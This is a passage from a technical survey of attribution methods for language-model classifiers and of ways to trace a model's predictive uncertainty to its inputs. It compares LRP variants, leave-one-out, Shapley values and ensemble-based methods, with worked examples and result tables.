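You and colleagues then compared several methods with leave-one-out on BERT models that classify film reviews, using short sentences from SST and long reviews from IMDB. They removed tokens with the attention mask, which stops the model from attending to them. The table shows each method's average correlation with the leave-one-out effects and the gap between the deletion curves for the least and most relevant tokens; a larger gap is better.

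| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP correlates with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP has a slightly larger gap. On IMDB, the correlations are almost equal, and CP-LRP has the larger gap. You et al. suggest that words in long reviews are more correlated with one another, which may be why CP-LRP loses its correlation advantage on IMDB.

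The difference of 0.04 between the two gaps on SST is too small to show which method is better. In a further experiment, the researchers varied which layers used CP-LRP's treatment of attention and which used AttnLRP's. The gap was 0.98 with CP-LRP's treatment in every layer except the first, and 0.79 with it in every layer. Changing the rule in one layer therefore moved the gap by 0.19, far more than the difference between the two methods.

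You et al. blame AttnLRP's lower correlation mainly on two errors in how it handles the softmax. The first is a structural bias, in which LRP may credit the inputs for the equal weights that the softmax returns by default. This objection seems to fit older rules better than AttnLRP, whose softmax rule gives no relevance to a logit of zero.

The second error comes from approximating the softmax with a straight line. Suppose two attention logits are both 10, so each weight is 0.5. Lowering the first logit to zero would reduce its weight to almost nothing, a change of about 0.5. The linear estimate multiplies the logit by the slope of the softmax at that point, $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.25$, and gives 2.5. This is five times too large, and impossible because a weight can't exceed 1. The estimate also misplaces relevance when it misses a large effect rather than exaggerating one, as in the cases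 You et al. describe.

The experiment with separate layers partly supports their diagnosis. On SST, using CP-LRP's treatment only in layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, compared with 0.29 for layers 1 to 6. On IMDB, however, the same change in layers 7 to 12 raised it only from 0.25 to 0.26, and changing just the last two layers lowered it to 0.20. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the softmax, because CP-LRP both skips the softmax and gives the values all of the relevance instead of half.

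The researchers acknowledge that their evidence comes from a toy example, BERT, and one simple attention network, and that they tested only some of the possible LRP rules. They also note that masking tokens may produce inputs unlike the training data. They offer no remedy, but suggest applying one rule to a whole attention block instead of a separate rule to each operation inside it.

### Whether leave-one-out should be the standard

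You et al. chose leave-one-out as the reference because it depends only on the model's outputs, so it gives equivalent networks the same attributions. But its deletion results are a reason for caution in using it as a reference. On SST, its gap of 0.78 is slightly below those of both LRP methods. On IMDB, it is only about half as large, partly because the deletion curves there remove tokens in blocks of 16, while leave-one-out measures the effect of removing a single token.

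On SST, leave-one-out was better than AttnLRP at finding tokens the model could do without. When the least relevant tokens were removed first, the output averaged 1.11 for leave-one-out and 0.88 for AttnLRP. AttnLRP was better at finding words whose removal together destroys the prediction. When the most relevant tokens were removed first, the output averaged 0.05 for AttnLRP and 0.33 for leave-one-out. One likely reason is that leave-one-out misses redundant words.

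The result also depends on how the test removes words. Ju and colleagues compared three attribution methods on a BERT model for film reviews. Leave-one-out did best when the test deleted words. A method that averages over likely replacements did best when the test replaced words. A third method, which scores a phrase by replacing the rest of the sentence with padding, did best when the test did the same to the words each method ranked as unimportant. They argue that a deletion test is itself an attribution method, so using it as a reference only measures how similar two methods are.

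That goes too far if the user only wants to know what removing a token would do, because the leave-one-out effect is then the correct answer. In that case, CP-LRP's correlation of 0.52 shows that it is a better, though still rough, substitute for removing single tokens from short reviews, but not that it is more faithful in general.

### Randomised models

Randomisation tests reverse the logic of equivalent networks by changing the model so drastically that the explanation should change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two such tests for image classifiers:

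- **Parameter randomisation** replaces the trained weights with random ones, either in one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output down to the input.
- **Label randomisation** trains a second model on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its explanations with those of the original.

Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced almost the same maps even after the researchers randomised every layer. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which highlights outlines without using a trained model.

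After randomisation, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of the scores by absolute value was still similar. But the correlation of the signed scores dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, so its shape remains visible whatever the model has learned, and a viewer could easily mistake such a map for a real explanation. The basic form of LRP has the same weakness on networks that have no biases and use ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero, because it is identical to gradient times input on those networks.

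The tests have confounders. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. Some of the change in the scores may therefore come from this noise rather than from the loss of what the model had learned.

The test result also depends on the task. If a picture contains only one object, highlighting it may be reasonable for almost any model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test by highlighting the correct object for each model, so its earlier failure was partly a result of the images.

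Passing is weak evidence in any case, since a method that returned new random numbers each time would pass parameter randomisation perfectly.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Several theorems prove that no attribution method can have certain combinations of properties. They concern different properties and are easy to overstate.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, considered piecewise-linear models, which divide the space of inputs into regions and apply one linear function in each. They asked for two properties:

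- **Completeness**, in a broad sense: the scores and the input together determine the output.
- **Weak dependence on the input:** within one region, the scores depend only on that region's weights and bias, so they stay the same as the input moves around inside it.

In general, no method can have both completeness and weak dependence. A linear function has one weight for each input plus a bias, while an attribution has only one score for each input. The functions $2x + 1$ and $2x + 3$ have the same slope, so if both get a score of 2, that score can't determine the output. The theorem excludes networks without biases, and it doesn't rule out methods with only one of the two properties, such as gradients, which lack completeness, and integrated gradients, which lack weak dependence.

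The most cited result comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It asks whether a feature's score can show how the model responds when that feature changes within some range around its current value. It makes four assumptions:

- The method is complete in the usual sense, so the scores add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline.
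- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- The feature can vary continuously, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range in question.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

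Under these assumptions, for any behaviour inside the range and any score, some model has that behaviour and that score for the feature. Suppose there is one feature, with input 1 and baseline 0. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B rises from 0 to 1.5 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.75, then falls with a slope of −2, so it also outputs 1 at $x = 1$. Completeness requires a score of $1 - 0 = 1$ for both models, but a small increase in $x$ raises the output of A and lowers that of B.

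Now suppose a user has to decide from the score alone which of two behaviours a model has. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the same for the second. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss already reaches the limit, with 0.5 for both. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet the theorem's conditions on the method, so a positive score doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the output is insensitive to the feature. The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients because they aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can reliably detect whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature.

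The theorem covers the worst case over all possible models, but trained models might be easier to explain. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. None of the networks processed language. The researchers tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

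Integrated gradients are both complete and linear, so *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) is wrong to describe this theorem as proving that the two properties can't coexist. The theorem concerns what a user can infer from a score, and it would hold even if all complete and linear methods agreed. It therefore doesn't prove that attribution methods must disagree with one another, as Sarpong and Commey's survey claims. Methods do often disagree, though. The survey mentions a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

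The theorem also doesn't cover some questions about text. If deleting a word means moving its embedding all the way to the baseline, the range includes the baseline and the third assumption fails. Integrated gradients are still not a safe guide to the effect of deleting a word, as the product of three numbers shows.

The theorem also doesn't directly cover AttnLRP. It assumes that a score depends only on the model's function, the input and the baseline, while AttnLRP's scores also depend on how the network computes that function. This violates implementation invariance, so falling outside the theorem is hardly an advantage. Methods that satisfy invariance can't easily avoid the theorem either. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a proof that if a method is invariant, complete and linear, and gives zero to inputs that don't affect the function, it must integrate gradients along some path from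 the baseline or average over several such paths. All of these methods are complete and linear.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing the model directly. In one of their examples, detecting whether any of ten features affects the output takes about 20,000 runs. For a language model, checking whether an answer depends on one sentence takes a single extra run.

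Caraker and colleagues' own theorem is about retraining. They consider rankings of features by overall importance and define three properties:

- A **faithful** ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it more importance.
- A **stable** ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- A **complete** ranking has no ties, which has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.

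The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, some trained model gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say income above the debt-to-income ratio. A stable ranking must then keep that order for every model. But a faithful ranking of the second model must put the debt-to-income ratio above income, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

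Caraker and colleagues propose averaging importance over many retrained models and reporting ties between features that turn out to be interchangeable. This would take a great deal of compute for a large language model, and it isn't necessary for explaining one released model, because the theorem allows a faithful and complete ranking of a single model. The theorem rules out extending that ranking to other models trained on the same data. Madsen and colleagues conclude more broadly that even a faithful explanation can be arbitrary when equally good models have different explanations. This is a serious objection if the explanation is supposed to reveal something about the world, such as which symptoms indicate a disease, but not if it is supposed to show why this particular model gave its answer.

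## Tracing a model's uncertainty to its input

Any attribution method that takes a number as its target can be applied to predictive entropy. But entropy behaves differently from a logit, and methods that work well for logits can miss the main cause of a model's uncertainty.

### Two words that cancel out

Suppose a model has two possible next tokens, "yes" and "no", and $d$ is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The probability of "yes" is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-d})$, and the entropy is

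$$H = -p \log p - (1-p) \log (1-p)$$

One word in the prompt adds 2 to $d$, another subtracts 2, and nothing else affects it. With both words present, $d$ is 0 and each token has a probability of 50%. The entropy is 0.693, the highest possible value for two tokens. If we remove either word, one token's probability rises to 88% and the entropy falls to 0.365.

| Method | Word that adds 2 | Word that subtracts 2 |
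|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.328 | 0.328 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, empty baseline | 0 | 0 |

The gradient of the entropy with respect to $d$ is $-d\,p(1-p)$, which is 0 when $d$ is 0 because the entropy peaks there. Integrated gradients also give each word zero, since the straight path from zero raises both words together and keeps $d$ at 0. For Shapley values, whichever word is added first lowers the entropy by 0.328 and the other raises it by the same amount, so each word's average contribution is zero.

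These zeros are correct as shares of a total. An empty prompt also has an entropy of 0.693, so there is no change to divide. But the empty prompt gives the model no evidence, while the full prompt gives it strong evidence for both answers. A user would need to supply information in one case and find out which of two statements is wrong in the other. The useful explanation is therefore the conflict itself, which we can measure as an interaction between the words:

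$$H(\text{both}) - H(\text{first only}) - H(\text{second only}) + H(\text{neither}) = 0.656$$

Each word alone lowers the entropy by 0.328. Its Shapley value is this effect plus half of the interaction, and the two cancel to give zero.

### Words that count against the answer

One remedy is to keep the answer's probability as the target and treat words with negative scores as causes of doubt. In the example, the word that subtracts 2 has a negative score for "yes", and the other word has a negative score for "no".

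In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, Chen, Du and Ji (2022) tested this idea on BERT and RoBERTa models that classified film reviews, toxic comments and political tweets. They scored words using leave-one-out and Shapley values estimated from 200 samples. In one review, which the model rated positive with 69% confidence, the lowest-scoring words were "dreadful" and "hard". Deleting them raised the confidence to 93%.

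The researchers repeated this on 1,000 examples per dataset, deleting the ten lowest-scoring words from each film review and the five lowest from each shorter text. Both methods found words that had held the confidence down, and Shapley values did better overall. The test is partly circular for leave-one-out, which already scores words by deleting them. In film reviews, the words that held confidence down included strong words for the opposite label, such as "great" in a review that RoBERTa classed as negative. They also included "not" and "no", which rarely appeared among the words supporting a label.

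In a user study, participants guessed the model's label from the highest-scoring words, then judged whether deleting the lowest-scoring words would raise its confidence. They did better on the confidence question in 9 of 12 comparisons. For example, when leave-one-out was used to explain BERT's output on film reviews, they were right 86.7% of the time about confidence and 63.3% about labels. But if deletion usually raised confidence, always answering "yes" would also have worked well, so the comparison is weak evidence that people understood the explanations.

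Negative attribution scores explain a model's uncertainty when words in the prompt favor another answer. They can't explain uncertainty caused by missing evidence, because when no word favors any answer, no word has a negative score.

### Comparing with a confident input

Shapley values gave zero in the example because the baseline was as uncertain as the prompt. With a confident baseline, almost all of the prompt's entropy is left to explain. Suppose we keep the word that adds 2 and replace the other with a word that adds 4. The logit difference becomes 6 and the entropy drops to 0.017. Only the replaced word changes between this baseline and the original prompt, so integrated gradients attribute the whole entropy difference of 0.676 to it. But "yes" and "no" were tied in the original prompt, so we could equally have chosen a baseline that favored "no", which would have attributed the whole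 difference to the word that adds 2.

Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, applied this idea to image classifiers. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them. They searched for a code whose image resembled the original and had the same predicted class, but whose prediction had almost no entropy. They then integrated gradients along a path between this code and the original image's code, so that the images along the way also looked realistic. The resulting pixel scores add up to roughly the entropy of the original prediction.

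To test the scores, they blurred pixels in order of how much each contributed to the entropy. The table gives the largest reduction in entropy from blurring up to 5% of the pixels in an image of a handwritten digit, or up to 10% in a photograph of a face that the model had to classify as smiling or not.

| Method | Digits | Smiles |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, plain baseline | 50.8% | 8.5% |
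| Integrated gradients, confident baseline | 87.2% | 21.5% |
| Confident baseline and realistic path | 86.6% | 38.9% |
| SHAP | 31.9% | – |
| LIME | 2.1% | 1.5% |

The confident baseline accounts for all of the improvement on digits. On faces, the realistic path adds almost as much improvement as the baseline does. The measure keeps the largest reduction in entropy reached so far, so it doesn't penalize a method if entropy later rises. The results also depend heavily on the strength of the blur. Applying the method to prompts would be harder because the points between two words' embeddings don't correspond to words.

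*CUE* does use an autoencoder on text, but it changes the classifier's internal representation of the text instead of the words. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *CUE*, placed the autoencoder between a trained language model and its final classification layer. The method has four steps:

1. Freeze the classifier and take the vector $e$ that represents the whole text.
2. Train the autoencoder to produce a similar vector $e'$ that gives nearly the same prediction but a higher entropy.
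3. Score each of the autoencoder's 100 dimensions by how closely its contribution to $e'$ points in the direction of the change, $e' - e$.
4. Score each token by how well its own vector matches the contributions of the highest-scoring dimensions.

The researchers tested CUE on four classifiers, built on ALBERT, DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa, and four datasets, covering grammatical acceptability, emotions and logical inference. They mainly measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. CUE had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 13 of the 16 combinations of classifier and dataset. For RoBERTa on grammatical acceptability, it cut the error from 0.110 to 0.047. These results show that the altered vectors give better-calibrated predictions, but they don't test whether CUE finds the words that caused the uncertainty.

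In a more direct test, Li and colleagues set some of the autoencoder's dimensions to zero. With BERT, zeroing the highest-ranked dimensions affected entropy and calibration more than zeroing lower-ranked ones on three datasets, but not on the grammatical acceptability dataset. The evidence for the token explanations consists of selected examples. In one, BERT labeled a complaint about moderators with "itchy trigger fingers" as disappointment instead of disapproval, and CUE highlighted that phrase. Masking the phrase reduced the uncertainty and changed the label. This supports that one explanation, but Li and colleagues didn't measure how often masking highlighted tokens has these effects.

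### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, and the variance of their outputs is a common measure of uncertainty. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) shows how to divide this variance among the inputs. Its method, CovLRP, runs LRP on each model and compares the results.

Let $y_m$ be the output of model $m$, and let $R_i^{(m)}$ be the relevance of input $i$ in that model. If LRP conserves relevance, each output is the sum of its relevances, and the average output $\bar{y}$ is the sum of the average relevances $\bar{R}_i$. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

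$$y_m - \bar{y} = \sum_i \big( R_i^{(m)} - \bar{R}_i \big)$$

We then square both sides and average over the $M$ models. Squaring the sum produces a product for every pair of inputs, and the average of each product is a covariance:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M} \sum_m (y_m - \bar{y})^2 = \sum_i \sum_j \text{Cov}(R_i, R_j)$$

The variance of the outputs is therefore exactly the sum of all the covariances between relevances, including each input's covariance with itself, which is its variance. Take three models and two words:

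| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of word A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relevance of word B | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Output | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |

Word A is much more relevant to the output, but its relevance is the same across the models, so word B accounts for all of the variance. Averaging the three explanations would give B a score of zero and hide its effect.

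Inputs can also offset each other. If a third word C had relevances of −1, 0 and 1, all three outputs would be 2 and their variance would be zero. B and C would each still have a variance of 0.67, but their negative covariance would cancel it. To get one score per input, Bley and colleagues use either its variance alone or its variance plus its covariances with all other inputs. The second score is zero for both B and C, and such scores always add up to $s^2$. The variances alone don't add up to $s^2$, but they show that the models assign different relevances to B and C even though their outputs match.

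The researchers tested CovLRP on seven regression tasks with numerical data, such as predicting house prices. They used ensembles of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout, which turns one network into many by switching off random neurons. For the 100 most uncertain examples in each task, they replaced the highest-scoring inputs with plausible values and tracked the variance. The table gives the average area under the variance curve, where lower is better.

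| Method | Ten networks | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| CovLRP, variances only | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| CovLRP, with covariances | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| Gradient times input in place of LRP, variances only | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| Ordinary LRP applied to the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.303 | 0.438 |

CovLRP consistently but modestly outperformed ordinary LRP, by 7% for the ten networks and 11% for dropout. Using variances alone worked better than including covariances, although variances alone leave out part of the total uncertainty. Bley and colleagues suggest this is because interactions between inputs become unreliable as the test replaces more values.

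In a second experiment, the researchers created a known cause of uncertainty by training five image classifiers to distinguish men from women without any photographs of people with eyeglasses. On photographs with eyeglasses, CovLRP traced much of the classifiers' disagreement to the glasses. After the classifiers were trained further on the missing photographs, the glasses contributed far less. The same experiment with hats gave the same result. This is better evidence than a deletion curve because the cause was known in advance, though the researchers examined only the 100 images whose uncertainty fell most.

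The covariances can themselves be informative. In a model of German electricity prices, disagreement during a storm came partly from the combination of high renewable production and low demand. The researchers then checked the whole month and found that uncertainty was higher whenever the gap between demand and renewable production was small.

### Concepts behind uncertain predictions

Scores for pixels or words explain one input at a time. In *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025) look for concepts that recur across a classifier's uncertain predictions. They measure uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and split the inputs into uncertain and certain groups. In each group, they break the classifier's internal activations for small patches of the input into a limited set of recurring patterns, which serve as the concepts. They then vary each concept's strength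 and measure how much this changes the probability that the input belongs to the uncertain group.

In one example, a classifier trained on dog breeds labelled a white wolf as a Samoyed. An explanation of the label pointed to a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, while an explanation of the uncertainty pointed to a wolf's head, fur and legs.

One test measured whether the concepts could separate different causes of uncertainty. The researchers gave an image classifier 1,000 photographs of dogs, with noise or blur added to 10% of them, and 150 photographs of things it had never seen. The task was to filter out the noisy and blurred images and keep the unfamiliar ones, which would be useful for further training. Ranking the images by total entropy gave an average score of 79.9, where higher is better. Ranking them by the importance of the noise concepts gave 86.1, and ranking them by how strongly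 those concepts were activated gave 88.4.

The comparison gives the concepts an advantage over entropy, because the researchers first used a separate classifier, instead of a person, to pick out the concepts that represented noise, and entropy had no similar help. The importance scores, which explain the uncertainty, also did worse than the activations alone. The experiment therefore shows that the concepts can be used to recognise noise, but gives little support to the scores that link them to uncertainty.

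The researchers also applied the method to a BERT model that predicted people's occupations from short biographies. Among uncertain predictions of "physician", the most important concept highlighted female pronouns, along with phrases such as "sleep medicine specialist". The concept's correlation with the person's recorded gender was only 0.3. Removing the concept changed some predictions and improved a measure of fairness between men and women by 0.0027, where the largest possible improvement from changing this class alone was 0.0069. The concept seems to contain some information about gender, but labeling it "gender" would be too simple.

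### An ensemble for a large language model

Training ten large language models to explain one answer would be far too expensive. *TokUR* (2025) makes an approximate ensemble by adding small random changes to one model's weights. The changes are low-rank, meaning that a few numbers per row and column determine each change to a large weight matrix. For each token, the method then calculates three quantities:

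- **Total uncertainty** is the entropy of the average probability distribution over all the copies.
- **Aleatoric uncertainty** is the average of the copies' separate entropies.
- **Epistemic uncertainty** is the difference between the two, which measures how much the copies disagree.

Consider two copies of the model that answered "yes" or "no":

| Logit differences in the two copies | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
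|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 2 and −2 | 0.693 | 0.365 | 0.328 |

In the top row, both copies give the two words relevances of 2 and −2, so the variance is zero and CovLRP gives each word a score of zero. CovLRP, like Shapley values, therefore fails to explain the conflict between the words. If the relevances in the bottom row are 3 and −1 in one copy and 1 and −3 in the other, the outputs have a variance of 4, and CovLRP with covariances gives each word a score of 2. CovLRP can explain disagreement between models, but not a conflict that is the same in every model.

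To apply CovLRP to a language model, we could run one AttnLRP backward pass for each altered copy, with the difference between two answers' logits as the target. The covariances would not add up exactly to the variance, because biases and AttnLRP's softmax rule absorb some relevance. It is also unclear whether copies with small random changes to their weights disagree in the same way as separately trained models. Bley and colleagues tested CovLRP only on numerical data and images, and it appears to be untested on large language models.

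Another low-compute substitute is to keep the weights fixed and vary the worked examples in the prompt. But the copies then receive different inputs, so some of the variance comes from the choice of examples rather than from gaps in what the model learned.

### Entropy in generative models

Little work has traced the uncertainty of generative language models to their prompts, and most of it dates from 2026. The closest to an ordinary attribution is Temperature Scope, which Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, designed to show which tokens control a model's confidence. It starts from the vector $y$ that the model multiplies by the unembedding matrix. If $y$ gets longer without changing direction, all the logits grow in proportion and the distribution becomes more sharply peaked. The score of token $t$ is the size of the gradient of this length with respect to the token's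 embedding:

$$\text{Influence}_t = \left\| \frac{\partial \|y\|}{\partial x_t} \right\|$$

One backward pass gives the scores for all tokens. Liu and colleagues tried the method on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 as it continued series of numbers. The highest scores fell on earlier stretches that resembled the most recent numbers when a series contained recurring patterns, and mostly on recent numbers when it was a random walk. In token-removal tests on six models and two datasets, Temperature Scope and a related method did significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings.

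Liu and colleagues prove that ranking tokens by their effect on the length of $y$ is the same as ranking them by their effect on entropy if the direction of $y$ stays fixed. This condition is restrictive because a conflict between words acts by changing the direction, which determines how the logits compare with one another. When "yes" and "no" have equal logits, changing the length multiplies both by the same number and leaves the entropy at 0.693. In Llama, the final normalisation also makes the vector's length depend on its direction, so the length can't change while the direction stays fixed. The scores are gradient sizes, which are never negative, so they don't show whether a token raises or lowers the entropy. Temperature Scope is a plausible guide to which tokens sharpen a forecast, but it isn't a general method for attributing entropy.

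Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, clarify parts of the prompt instead of deleting them. This works better for ambiguity because deleting "the city" from "How tall is the tallest building in the city?" makes the question vaguer, while naming the city shows how much of the uncertainty came from that phrase.

Their method, ShaQ, uses language models for every step. One finds the ambiguous phrases, and another writes possible clarifications of each. A third answers the question under every combination of clarifications, and a fourth groups the answers by meaning. The value of clarifying a set of phrases $A$ is the average fall in entropy:

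$$v(A) = H(Y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}\big[ H(Y \mid x, C_A) \big]$$

Here $Y$ is the answer, $x$ is the question and $C_A$ stands for the clarifications of the phrases in $A$. Each phrase's score is its Shapley value. The scores are never negative, and they add up to the total entropy that clarification removes. The remaining entropy has other sources, such as the model not knowing the height of the building.

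Leave-one-out would measure how much clarifying a phrase reduces the entropy after every other phrase has been clarified. Suppose two phrases each have two equally likely readings, and changing either reading switches the answer between "yes" and "no". The answer's entropy is 0.693. Clarifying one phrase doesn't reduce it, but clarifying both reduces it to zero. Leave-one-out would therefore give each phrase 0.693, which adds up to twice the correct total, while Shapley values give each phrase 0.347.

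Lee and colleagues are also concerned that leave-one-out can give a phrase too little credit. In "The man in the suit walked into the bank", learning that the man is a robber almost rules out a riverbank, so clarifying "bank" afterwards adds little. But their calculation draws the clarifications of each phrase independently, which excludes this kind of overlap, so leave-one-out can never give a phrase too little credit there, though it can still give too much.

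They tested whether the total score separated ambiguous inputs from clear ones. The AUROCs were as follows:

| Method | AmbigQA with GPT-4 | AmbiEnt with GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 57.2% | 57.6% |
| Clarifying the whole input at once | 60.7% | 55.4% |
| Leave-one-out | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| ShaQ | 65.8% | 77.7% |

ShaQ's advantage is large on AmbiEnt, a set of logical inference problems, but less certain on AmbigQA, a set of factual questions. When GPT-5.4 mini answered the AmbigQA questions, clarifying the whole input scored slightly higher than ShaQ, at 64.6% against 63.6%. The gap between ShaQ and leave-one-out is also hard to explain from the theory. For a question with one ambiguous phrase, the two methods give the same total by definition, and for two phrases the leave-one-out total is at most twice ShaQ's. Much of the gap probably comes from how the study estimated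 the entropies.

These figures test the total uncertainty, not whether ShaQ attributes it to the right phrase. To test that, Lee and colleagues had a language model play a user who revised ambiguous questions with the help of the scores. Revisions guided by ShaQ lowered the entropy by 0.039 and changed 5.5 words on average, compared with 0.033 and 6.5 words when the simulated user had only a semantic entropy score. The improvement is small. In a simulated medical interview, ShaQ also marked the phrase "pretty dark" in a patient's description of phlegm, and the doctor next asked whether the phlegm contained blood.

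In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) track when four kinds of doubt arise in a model's written reasoning: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each kind, they collect words that express doubt and words that express certainty, and use the J-lens to find the matching directions in the residual stream. They subtract the average certainty direction from the average doubt direction to get one direction per kind, then adjust the four to be at right angles to each other. Projecting the model's internal vector onto these directions gives four scores for every token it writes.

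In one example, Qwen3.5 was asked whether Hamlet was left-handed and loved Ophelia. The scores indicated incompleteness where the model wrote that Shakespeare never specifies Hamlet's handedness, and conflicting evidence where it contrasted his love with his cruelty. The map shows each kind of uncertainty as a share of the total, so a token always shows a mixture, even when the model has almost no uncertainty.

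The researchers also added each direction to the model's internal vectors, which could make it give hesitant answers to simple questions. This shows that the directions affect what the model writes, but not that "ambiguity" is the right label for a particular token. The map also covers only the words the model writes. In the "yes" or "no" example, it might indicate conflicting evidence, which ordinary entropy can't, but we would still need an attribution method to find the two words responsible.

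### Testing uncertainty attributions

A deletion test for uncertainty removes the input features with the highest attribution scores and checks whether the model's uncertainty falls. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* that removing features produces unusual inputs, which can create new uncertainty, so even a correct attribution may fail the test.

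They compared eight measures on two small networks, one that rated wines from 11 chemical properties and one that recognised handwritten digits. Every attribution was the variance of explanations across dropout copies, as in CovLRP, but the underlying explanation methods differed. One measure was whether repeating the calculation gave the same ranking of inputs. For another, they moved one input to four standard deviations above its average and checked whether it rose in the ranking. An input that climbs from fourth place to first scores 0.75, and one that falls gets a negative score. The table shows results for the wine network with standard dropout.

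| Measure | LRP | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ranking when repeated (higher is better) | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Rise of the altered input (higher is better) | 0.715 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
| Deletion test (lower is better) | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.219 | 1.209 |

SHAP and LIME use random samples, so their scores vary even when the model stays the same. Taking the variance across copies of the model mixes this noise with real disagreement between them, which explains why the two methods' rankings are near-random. The problem barely showed in the deletion test results, so a researcher who relied on that test alone could have chosen a method whose scores change from run to run.

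On digits, the altered parts of the image fell in the ranking for every method. Schiller and colleagues leave open whether the attributions or the way they altered the images caused this. They also introduced a measure that compares each attribution with a mathematical approximation of how dropout should affect it. This measure had almost no correlation with how far the altered input rose in the ranking, although both are meant to show whether added uncertainty reaches the right scores. A close match with the approximation mainly confirms that the calculation behaves as expected, so altering the input is the more informative test where it works.

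None of these measures has a standard version for generated text. The nearest equivalent to the eyeglasses experiment would be to insert a sentence that contradicts another in the document, confirm that the model's entropy rises, and check whether the attribution ranks both sentences highly. Gradient times input could fail this test even if the gradient is exact.

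## Predicting uncertain and wrong answers from relevance and internal concepts

A method that predicts errors only has to rank answers so that the unreliable ones come first, and it can do this without explaining anything. What counts as unreliable differs between studies. Some researchers predict how much a model's answers vary when they repeat the question. Others predict whether an answer is wrong, or whether a statement lacks support in the document, image or recording that the model received. These outcomes can come apart, as in some invented cases where a model answers questions about a document on Australia:

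| Case | Answers vary | Wrong | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document names Canberra as the capital, and the model always answers "Sydney" | No | Yes | Yes |
| The document mistakenly names Sydney, and the model always repeats this | No | Yes | No |
| The document leaves out the capital, and the model always answers "Canberra" from memory | No | No | Yes |
| The question asks for any city in the document, and the model names a different one each time | Yes | No | No |

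A score based only on variation would treat the first three cases as equally safe. Researchers use "hallucination" for both wrong answers and unsupported statements, so a study's results depend on how it labelled its examples.

### Relevance when answers vary

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Response Uncertainty and Probe Modeling*, studied variation. They started from a failure. A probe is a simple model that predicts a fact from a language model's internal activations, and theirs could not learn the prices of fashion products on Amazon. When they asked GPT-4 for the prices directly, its answers were highly inconsistent. They suspected that the two problems were related and tested this in four steps:

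1. Ask a model the same question about 20 times, such as the year in which George Washington died, and compute the variance of its answers.
2. Sort all the questions in a dataset by this variance and divide them into overlapping groups.
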